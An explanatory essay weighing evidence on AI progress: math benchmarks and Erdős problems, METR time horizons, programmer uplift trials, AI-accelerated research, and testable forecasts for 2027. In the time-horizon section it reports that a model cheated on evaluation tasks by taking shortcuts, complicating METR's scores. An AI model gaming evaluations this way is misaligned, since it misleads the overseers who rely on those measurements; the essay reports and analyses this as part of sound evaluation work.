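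Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs of 2025 models to estimate how many problems any of them could solve with enough attempts. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. The limit was real for those models, but newer models built by the same method passed it within a year. Even in May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave a score of 90% or more only a 4% chance.

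Benchmark saturation is only weak evidence against Ruthenis's view, because he expected high scores and thought they would mean little. These problems have known answers that a program can check, and he thought training would work on problems of that kind.

### The Erdős problems

Open problems are a harder test, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems in mathematics, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Some are famous, while others have attracted almost no attention. Erdős posed Problem 1102 in 1981, but its page had no comments until October 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The first commenter worked in customer support and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics.

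That same month, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found them in ten existing papers. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Ruthenis had predicted reports like this one, in which an apparent discovery turns out not to be one when someone examines it.

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao listed general difficulties in judging AI results. Companies announce successes and leave out failures. They seldom disclose the cost or how much human experts steered the model. Parts of a solution may also already be in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to address these problems. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures from 65 problems, each of which would be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person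 settled it. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no human help.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none, as Adamczewski and Burnham (2026), in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, reported in September. They then gave Astra more money and more attempts, and it solved five conjectures at least once:

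| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution of problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than the benchmark's $300 limit, so the 3% depends a lot on that limit. Another 172 attempts on the other conjectures all failed. In total, the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved.

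The score also measures skill at writing Lean. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the ordinary proof could cite. A model with a correct argument could therefore run out of money before finishing the formal version.

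By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions by people, and many of the 17 came from one OpenAI release, so it isn't comparable with Astra's two or five.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most came from one fixed procedure, which used as much computing on average as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A few were produced differently, including the work on the Riemann zeta function.

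Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%. This is rough, since one family may answer several problems and OpenAI left out results it thought too minor, but it is at least based on a count of attempts. When OpenAI announced ten major results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it gave the cost of each success, under $2,000, but not the number of failures.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719, and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. Errors in those proofs are very unlikely if the Lean statements match the original problems. Humans had to check the other 58%. At publication, mathematicians had not confirmed the claims about the most famous problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture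 in computer science, and the panel of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted had not endorsed the results.

The panel had also asked companies to disclose their prompts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI did not publish them, so Tao's question about human steering is still unanswered for this release.

### Whether mathematics is solved

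Ruthenis did not define "solved", so the answer depends on what he meant. Models now answer nearly all the hardest problems that have known answers, and they have proved new results that experts consider important. Bloom had criticised people for using his website to measure AI, but he and Adamczewski now describe the solutions of three famous Erdős problems as a watershed for AI in mathematical research. In September, according to Business Standard, OpenAI said an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If that solution holds up, it will be a bigger landmark than the Erdős solutions.

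But a model given an important open problem will still probably fail. Most problems remained open on either count above, the 9% or the 17 of 68. The results are also little evidence of whether models can choose good questions or invent new concepts, because people posed the problems.

Models have therefore not met the exception if "solved" means that they can settle most questions mathematicians ask. Even so, Ruthenis expected much less than has happened. He thought that faster proofs would not transform even mathematics, and that reports of AI making discoveries on its own would prove misleading or cherry-picked. The October 2025 episode fits the second prediction, but Astra's proofs do not, because the problems, the budget and the checking program were all fixed in advance.

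These proofs also refute the literal version of his claim about training data. None of the models that Epoch AI tested had training data later than June 2026, and all 68 conjectures were still open in August. The claim can still hold if a new combination of known methods counts as close to the training data. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that such combinations often solve open problems, and that experts may need a long time to recognise a new idea. A feature in Nature reported that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. By contrast, Physics World reported that Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, thought GPT-5.4's proof of Problem 1196 was elegant enough for Erdős's imaginary book of perfect proofs.

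Before a model tries a problem, testers could ask five specialists to list the methods they think might work. If the model's proof uses a method that none of them listed, it went beyond what they considered within reach. Testers would also have to run older models on the same problem before calling the result a step forward. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* complains that OpenAI did not do this for the unit-distance result.

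### Staying on course as tasks grow

Ruthenis wrote that software agents broke down once a program became complex enough. By 2026 that was much less true. Astra spent 15 hours on one of the two proofs that counted towards its benchmark score and 16 hours on the other, and one wrong step would have invalidated either proof. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar claim about software engineering in its title.

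An earlier dispute shows that a badly designed test can easily look like evidence for this limit. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero, which many people took as proof that the models did not really reason.

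Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the puzzles had no solution. In one, pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three. The rules make this impossible with six or more pairs, but the models were still marked as failing. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, more than the models could write out in one answer. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, the models wrote one.

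*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated earlier puzzle experiments and found that models could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs, as long as a solution existed, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, which takes only 255 moves. Anyone who forecasts that models will fail as a task grows should first confirm that the largest version has a solution and that the answer fits within the model's output limit.

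The model gets constant feedback in the long proofs and the large programming tasks. Lean rejects a bad step at once, and a program that doesn't run produces an error message. Ruthenis's claim about complexity may still hold for long tasks without such feedback, so it is hard to separate from his claim about work that is difficult to check.

### Work that only people can judge

This claim has held up best, though partly because few people have tested it. One reader of Ruthenis's forecast observed that models soon beat benchmarks that are easy to check, and that nobody uses the ones that are hard to check. Companies also train models on what they can check. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of firms that build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argued that this approach would be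 pointless if models were close to learning as people do.

Kirgis and colleagues tried the harder kind of test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Kirgis takes AI progress seriously, having written four months earlier in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) that recent advances had dramatically changed the timeline for major risks.

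Two cases can't establish much. If the agents had a 50% chance of satisfying the judges each time, they would fail twice in a row 25% of the time. If they had a 10% chance, they would do so 81% of the time. The result favours the lower figure by about 3 to 1. The judges had also answered the same questions, so they may have been hard on answers that differed from their own.

First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, is larger and has stricter judging. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but never published. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. The referees also judged novelty, writing quality and citation accuracy. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This result counts against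 Ruthenis, because people rather than a program did the checking. But a proof is still right or wrong, and the contributors had already chosen the questions and knew each had a short answer. Nobody seems to have run a test of this size on research where choosing the question is part of the work.

In other sciences it can be unclear what the model contributed. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, because "helped" can mean anything from suggesting a hypothesis to writing up someone else's.

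Ruthenis described a similar case in 2025. Scientists gave a model a problem that they already knew was ready to be solved, then picked the right hypothesis from several that it suggested. In his view, choosing the problem was most of the work. To avoid crediting the model with the scientists' work, someone independent should record everything the scientists tell the model, and the model should commit to one hypothesis before any expert sees its list.

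He also claimed that models left to themselves pick out the good ideas on their own lists no more often than chance. Researchers could test this cheaply. A model would write 20 research ideas on each of 100 topics and name its favourite each time, and experts would then rank each list without knowing which idea it chose. A model that picks at random would choose an idea from the experts' top quarter about 25 times, and would have only about a 3% chance of doing so 34 times or more. A model with good judgement should easily pass 34.

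### Two forecasts for the end of 2027

The best version of the sceptic's claim is now narrower than Ruthenis's. It is that models can handle proofs, programs and games but still can't do research whose quality only experts can judge. A sceptic could forecast that "by 31 December 2027, no AI system on public sale will win 12 or more of 40 comparisons with human researchers." Each comparison would start from a question that people have answered in a finished but unpublished paper. The system would get the question, two weeks and the same computing budget as the paper's authors, with no human help. An editor would put both papers into the same style, and three specialists would choose the better one without knowing which the AI wrote.

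A system as good as the authors would win about 20 comparisons and would have less than a 1% chance of winning fewer than 12. If nobody runs the test by the deadline, the question is void. At a guess, a sceptic might give the forecast an 80% chance of being correct and an optimist 30%. With those figures, a correct forecast would favour the sceptic's view by 2.7 to 1, and a wrong one would favour the optimist's by 3.5 to 1.

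The optimist's best reply is that AI research is unusually easy to check, so models can speed it up before they have good judgement about anything else. Another reader of Ruthenis's forecast gave the example of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 improvements, all measurable with a clock. Companies' own figures on how much of their research AI does, and METR's estimate for Anthropic, also support this reply.

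Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. For example, an agent that optimises training time on one small model might find tricks that don't help anywhere else.

The optimist's forecast should therefore include something the agent can't measure while it works: "By 31 December 2027, an AI agent on public sale will start from the contest's record as of 1 January 2027 and, within 30 days and without human help, cut the training time by at least a third with no loss of quality. The same changes will cut the time by at least a fifth for a model ten times as large, trained on different text that the agent has never seen." An optimist might give this 70% and a sceptic 25%. If the agent meets the target for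 the small model but not for the large one, the forecast is wrong, and that result would support Reed's objection.

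## Extrapolating task length and research speed to a date

Most forecasts of AGI within a few years rest on four steps. First, the tasks that models can finish keep getting longer. Second, AI comes to do the programming at the leading AI companies. Third, AI research goes faster. Fourth, the better models it produces speed it up again. Any step can fail even if the earlier ones hold, so each needs its own forecast.

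### How METR measures a time horizon

The evidence for the first step comes mainly from METR's time horizons, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

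P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

t is the human time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those two points imply a shallow success curve, with β about 0.6. On that curve, the model would succeed on 91% of 15-minute tasks, 33% of 40-hour tasks and 17% of 167-hour tasks (a working month), and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

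A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the code might do the same task much faster.

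### From 12 hours to a working month

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By 2026 many forecasters thought the recent pace was faster. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

A working month is 167 hours, 13.9 times Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, so the horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach a month. The table gives the dates when that would happen, counting from February 2026.

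| Starting point | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% success | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 1 hour 10 minutes at 80% success | June 2028 | April 2030 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by one to two years, which is more than the difference between the two doubling times at 50%. The date also depends on the starting model. Ramez Naam's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, an 80% horizon of about four hours. Starting from there with a four-month doubling time gives a date of about January 2028.

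By December 2027 the 50% horizon should be about 540 hours on the faster trend and about 106 hours on the slower one. A measurement near either number would favor that trend, but one around 240 hours would fit both about equally badly. An estimate for late 2026 is already ambiguous. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Benjamin Todd converted scores on Anthropic's internal index into a task length of 30–40 hours for the best available models. If that is the length at 50% success, his estimate is closer to the slower trend, which predicted 29 hours for November, than to the faster one, which predicted 57.

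### Problems at the long end

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test suite has too few tasks that long. Adding more would take a lot of skilled labor. For example, timing three people on each of 20 month-long tasks would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work for one person.

When few tasks decide the result, judgement calls about individual runs matter more. In June 2026 METR gave three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated, and said the figures were not robust. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure or a success, or leave it out. Each choice is defensible, because the model did not do the task but might have done it honestly if it had not found a shortcut.

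The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, found that counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out of the trend.

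An error in the task times may not cancel in late 2027, because METR will by then be relying on newly timed, much longer tasks, and the error would mostly affect the newest models. An error by a factor of 2.3 could turn a true horizon of 106 hours into a measured 244 hours, or a true 540 hours into a measured 235. Either trend could then produce the ambiguous result.

Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how human time translates into difficulty for AI, rather than assuming the relationship. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth around 2023 and 2024 overstates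 how much the models improved. But the horizon kept rising quickly after it passed 30 minutes, where each doubling is harder, so the later growth looks more impressive after this correction.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The update also includes tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Exponential growth on checkable tasks can evidently continue while models stay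 weak at the work that directs research.

### Whether the curve is bending

The early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost the same as an exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. Their curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

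That comparison unfairly favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted a line to the logarithms. With errors measured in minutes, a 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon gives a squared error of 256, but a tenfold overestimate of a one-minute horizon gives only 81. The score therefore mostly reflects how well a curve fits the last few models. The S-curve also has the advantage of an extra parameter.

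The simple S-curve soon failed. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around two hours, so the ceiling was about four hours. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR published a horizon for Opus 4.6 several times higher than that ceiling, and a correction in March left it at about 12 hours. METR's newer suite gives higher values, but the change raised GPT-5's horizon by only about 50%, too little to explain the difference.

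Ge and colleagues also built a model that multiplies two parts, the basic ability of language models and their trained skill at reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look roughly exponential until the last component levels off. So the steady growth so far is consistent with a plateau ahead, unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives.

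This version matches METR's projection until about July 2026, so the newest measurements are its first real test. If the November update still finds exponential growth, that would be evidence against an early plateau. However, Ge and colleagues offered their model to show how fragile the forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own.

Growth could slow without reaching a plateau. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget. Companies could quickly multiply their spending on reinforcement learning while it was small, but after that, this spending can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

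A forecast for the first step could read: "By 31 December 2027, an evaluator that does not develop leading models will publish a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours for some model, using at least 20 tasks that each took skilled people more than 80 hours. Runs in which the model cheats count as failures." If nobody builds such a set of tasks, the forecast is void. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 might give it a 70% probability, and someone who expects AGI after 2040 might give it 25%. These probabilities are guesses, as are those for the three forecasts below.

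### From long tasks to automated programming

Even if a forecast of the time horizon is correct, predicting when an automated coder will arrive also requires an assumption about how long a horizon it needs. The original model behind *AI 2027* extended METR's trend to an assumed threshold and gave substantial weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

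In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of that model. He argued that the faster curve had little justification, fitted past data poorly, and made the starting point almost irrelevant. The last objection follows from the arithmetic. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings takes less than 10T months in total.

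If the first doubling of task length takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a model that starts at 15 minutes reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in about 34 months. A model that starts at one second gets there in about 41 months. Its starting task length is 900 times shorter, but it arrives only seven months later. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the delay would be 44 months. The forecast with shrinking doubling times therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on what models can do now.

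Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but defended faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that could handle tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so growth must speed up at some point if such an AI is possible. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show when the curve will bend upwards or by how much.

The AI Futures Project later replaced the model with one that estimates how much progress in computing and software an automated coder would require. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues conceded that basing this estimate on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and forecasters who disagree about the shape of the curve get very different dates. In April, Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to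 one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change moves the date about six months earlier.

They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the ratio of programmers' speed with AI to their speed without it. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table varies only the starting value.

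| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's follow-up trial | May 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's follow-up trial | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

Better measurements of uplift could narrow this range a lot, but good ones are rare. In METR's first randomized trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

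METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that would sometimes forbid it. The tools have also improved since, so the top two rows of the table understate the uplift from current AI. But the first trial gives good reason to distrust the bottom row, because the developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

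The August forecasts for an automated coder reflect the same uncertainty. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would come after October 2070. All three forecasts use the same model with different inputs.

This forecast would test the second step: "By 31 December 2027, a randomized trial with at least 50 professional programmers, run by someone outside the AI companies, will find that AI lets them finish their own work at least five times as fast." Under the simple model, uplift at that date would be about 11 if it starts at 2, but only 3 if it starts at 1.2. The researchers should draw tasks from each programmer's list before deciding which ones allow AI, and pay enough to keep programmers who are enthusiastic about AI in the trial. The forecaster with short timelines might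 give the forecast a 50% probability, and the other forecaster 10%. The question is void if nobody runs such a trial.

### From faster programming to faster research

Suppose researchers spend half their time programming and need the same mix of programming and other work as before. If AI makes the programming 20 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other work, research goes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/20) = 1.9 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the speed of research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, applies the same limit to code output. If the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, a company can't usefully produce more than twice as much code. When a company reports a larger increase, some of the extra code may contribute little to research.

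The companies have begun to publish figures on AI's part in their research. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models did the rating. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November, reports how often agents complete research tasks on their own. The last two rows of this table are rough time-horizon estimates, made by drawing a curve like METR's through OpenAI's two success rates.

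| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's trend, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam's criticism is about the 80% horizon. After adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he also gets 16 minutes, and he gives about nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long.

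Naam is right that the benchmarks overstate how reliably agents do real work. But a researcher who can quickly see whether an agent has succeeded can use one that fails half the time by running it again, so the fast-growing number is the relevant one for such work. The success rate also varies widely by job, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

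OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies that agents make people about 1.7 times as productive. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12 times. Differences between the companies and the questions can't plausibly explain all of that gap. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and METR considered the October polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

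Timelines depend on whether models improve faster as a result, and until November no published estimate had reached a sustained doubling of pace. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

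*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the estimate was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The 1.4 estimate suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than moving the frontier. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. It adds that the index covers easily checked tasks.

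The cause is also in dispute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that explaining the speedup would help others go faster, and promises a separate report from Anthropic.

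The evidence so far supports a real acceleration of roughly 1.4 to 2 times, over one year at one company. Showing a sustained doubling would take another year of data, which suggests this forecast: "From November 2026 to October 2027, Anthropic's or OpenAI's models will improve at least twice as fast on the company's capability index as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with training compute growing no faster. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models will publish the estimate by 31 December 2027, and the 95% interval for the speedup will lie wholly above 1.5 times." The two forecasters might give this probabilities of 65% and 20%. If neither company allows the access, the question is void.

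### Whether progress feeds on itself

If the pace of progress has really doubled, Cotra argues, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than two times. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If the two have contributed equally to growth, and compute keeps growing as before, software progress has to be 3 times as fast for the total pace to double, or 2.5 times as fast if software contributed two-thirds of the growth. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a labour speedup of 4–9 times, which she raises to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

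She notes that this fits the figure of 12 times that Anthropic's staff gave in polls. This is weak support, though, because METR puts little weight on those polls and the calculation depends on how much labour contributes relative to experiments. If labour counted for a third and experiments for two-thirds, a 2.5- to 3-fold rise in software progress would need a labour speedup of 16–27 times.

A tenfold speedup is also hard to reconcile with the limit on how much research gains from faster programming. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, AI would have to make that work five times as fast even if programming took no time. Models that can't design a useful test for METR probably don't speed it up that much. Either programming and monitoring take up much more than half of the work at Anthropic, or AI contributes less to the acceleration than METR thinks.

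The size of the speedup now doesn't determine whether the loop sustains itself. Suppose a company runs AI researchers on a fixed amount of computing power. Each doubling of software efficiency lets it run twice as many of them, but each doubling also takes more research than the last, say 1.5 times as much. If twice as many AI researchers do research twice as fast, each doubling takes 1.5/2, or 75%, as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next two take 4.5 and 3.4 months, and any number of doublings takes less than two years in total.

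If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling the number of researchers without adding computing makes research only 1.41 times as fast. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research, it takes 1.5/1.41, or about 1.06, times as long, and the loop slowly fades. The assumption that makes the present labour speedup look enormous therefore also makes it harder for progress to sustain itself without more computing. The figure of 1.5 is only an example, and whether the loop fades depends on the real one. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, according to Infobae, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

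The AI Futures authors tried several ways of turning METR's estimate into a date for a superhuman AI researcher. These are the results that Lifland and colleagues report:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulated histories that match the current speedup | February 2027 |
| Skill at choosing research directions, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
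| Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Uplift that Anthropic's staff report, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Every row relies on METR's report or Anthropic's figures, and therefore on one company. The first row also uses only histories that match the present speedup. The full model had given that speedup a very low probability, so these histories are its most extreme ones, and their dates mean little if the model is faulty. Selecting histories that also match a speedup of only 1.2 times in May gives later dates.

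In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. They now think that one part of it, how much AI speeds up research in late 2026, is five months ahead of the scenario. The two estimates can both be right, because the February figure covers all of the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025.

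If progress feeds on itself, the speedup should keep growing. The paper's figures are 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, so the extra speed grew 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. If it kept growing 3.5-fold every six months, the speedup would be about 5.6 times in August 2027 and nearly 10 by that November. If AI instead gave research a one-time boost, the speedup would stay near 1.7. Even a noisy measurement could distinguish these two cases.

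The last forecast is therefore: "By 31 December 2027, an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models will estimate that some company's models improved at least four times as fast from May to October 2027 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with training compute growing no faster." A forecaster who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 might give this 40%, and one who expects AGI after 2040 might give it 4%. A yes would favour short timelines by 10 to 1, but a no would favour long ones by only 1.6 to 1, because the loop could still start later. If a leading company pauses training for more than 60 days, forecasters instead use a second probability that they wrote down in advance.

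## How written forecasts about AI have turned out

Nobody can score forecasts for the end of 2027 yet, but the dates for several older sets have passed. The forecasters, and sometimes outsiders, have compared them with what happened, so we can see what each side tends to get wrong.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario gives numbers for particular months, which makes it easier to grade than most forecasts. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its numbers for 2025 with actual outcomes. For each one they estimated a "pace of progress", meaning how fast the real quantity moved relative to the scenario, so a pace of 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. Leading companies in the scenario reached $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI took six months, so on those dates its pace was about a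 third.

| Part | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | A rising curve | 1.04 times the pace of one version of the curve, 0.66 times the pace of another |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
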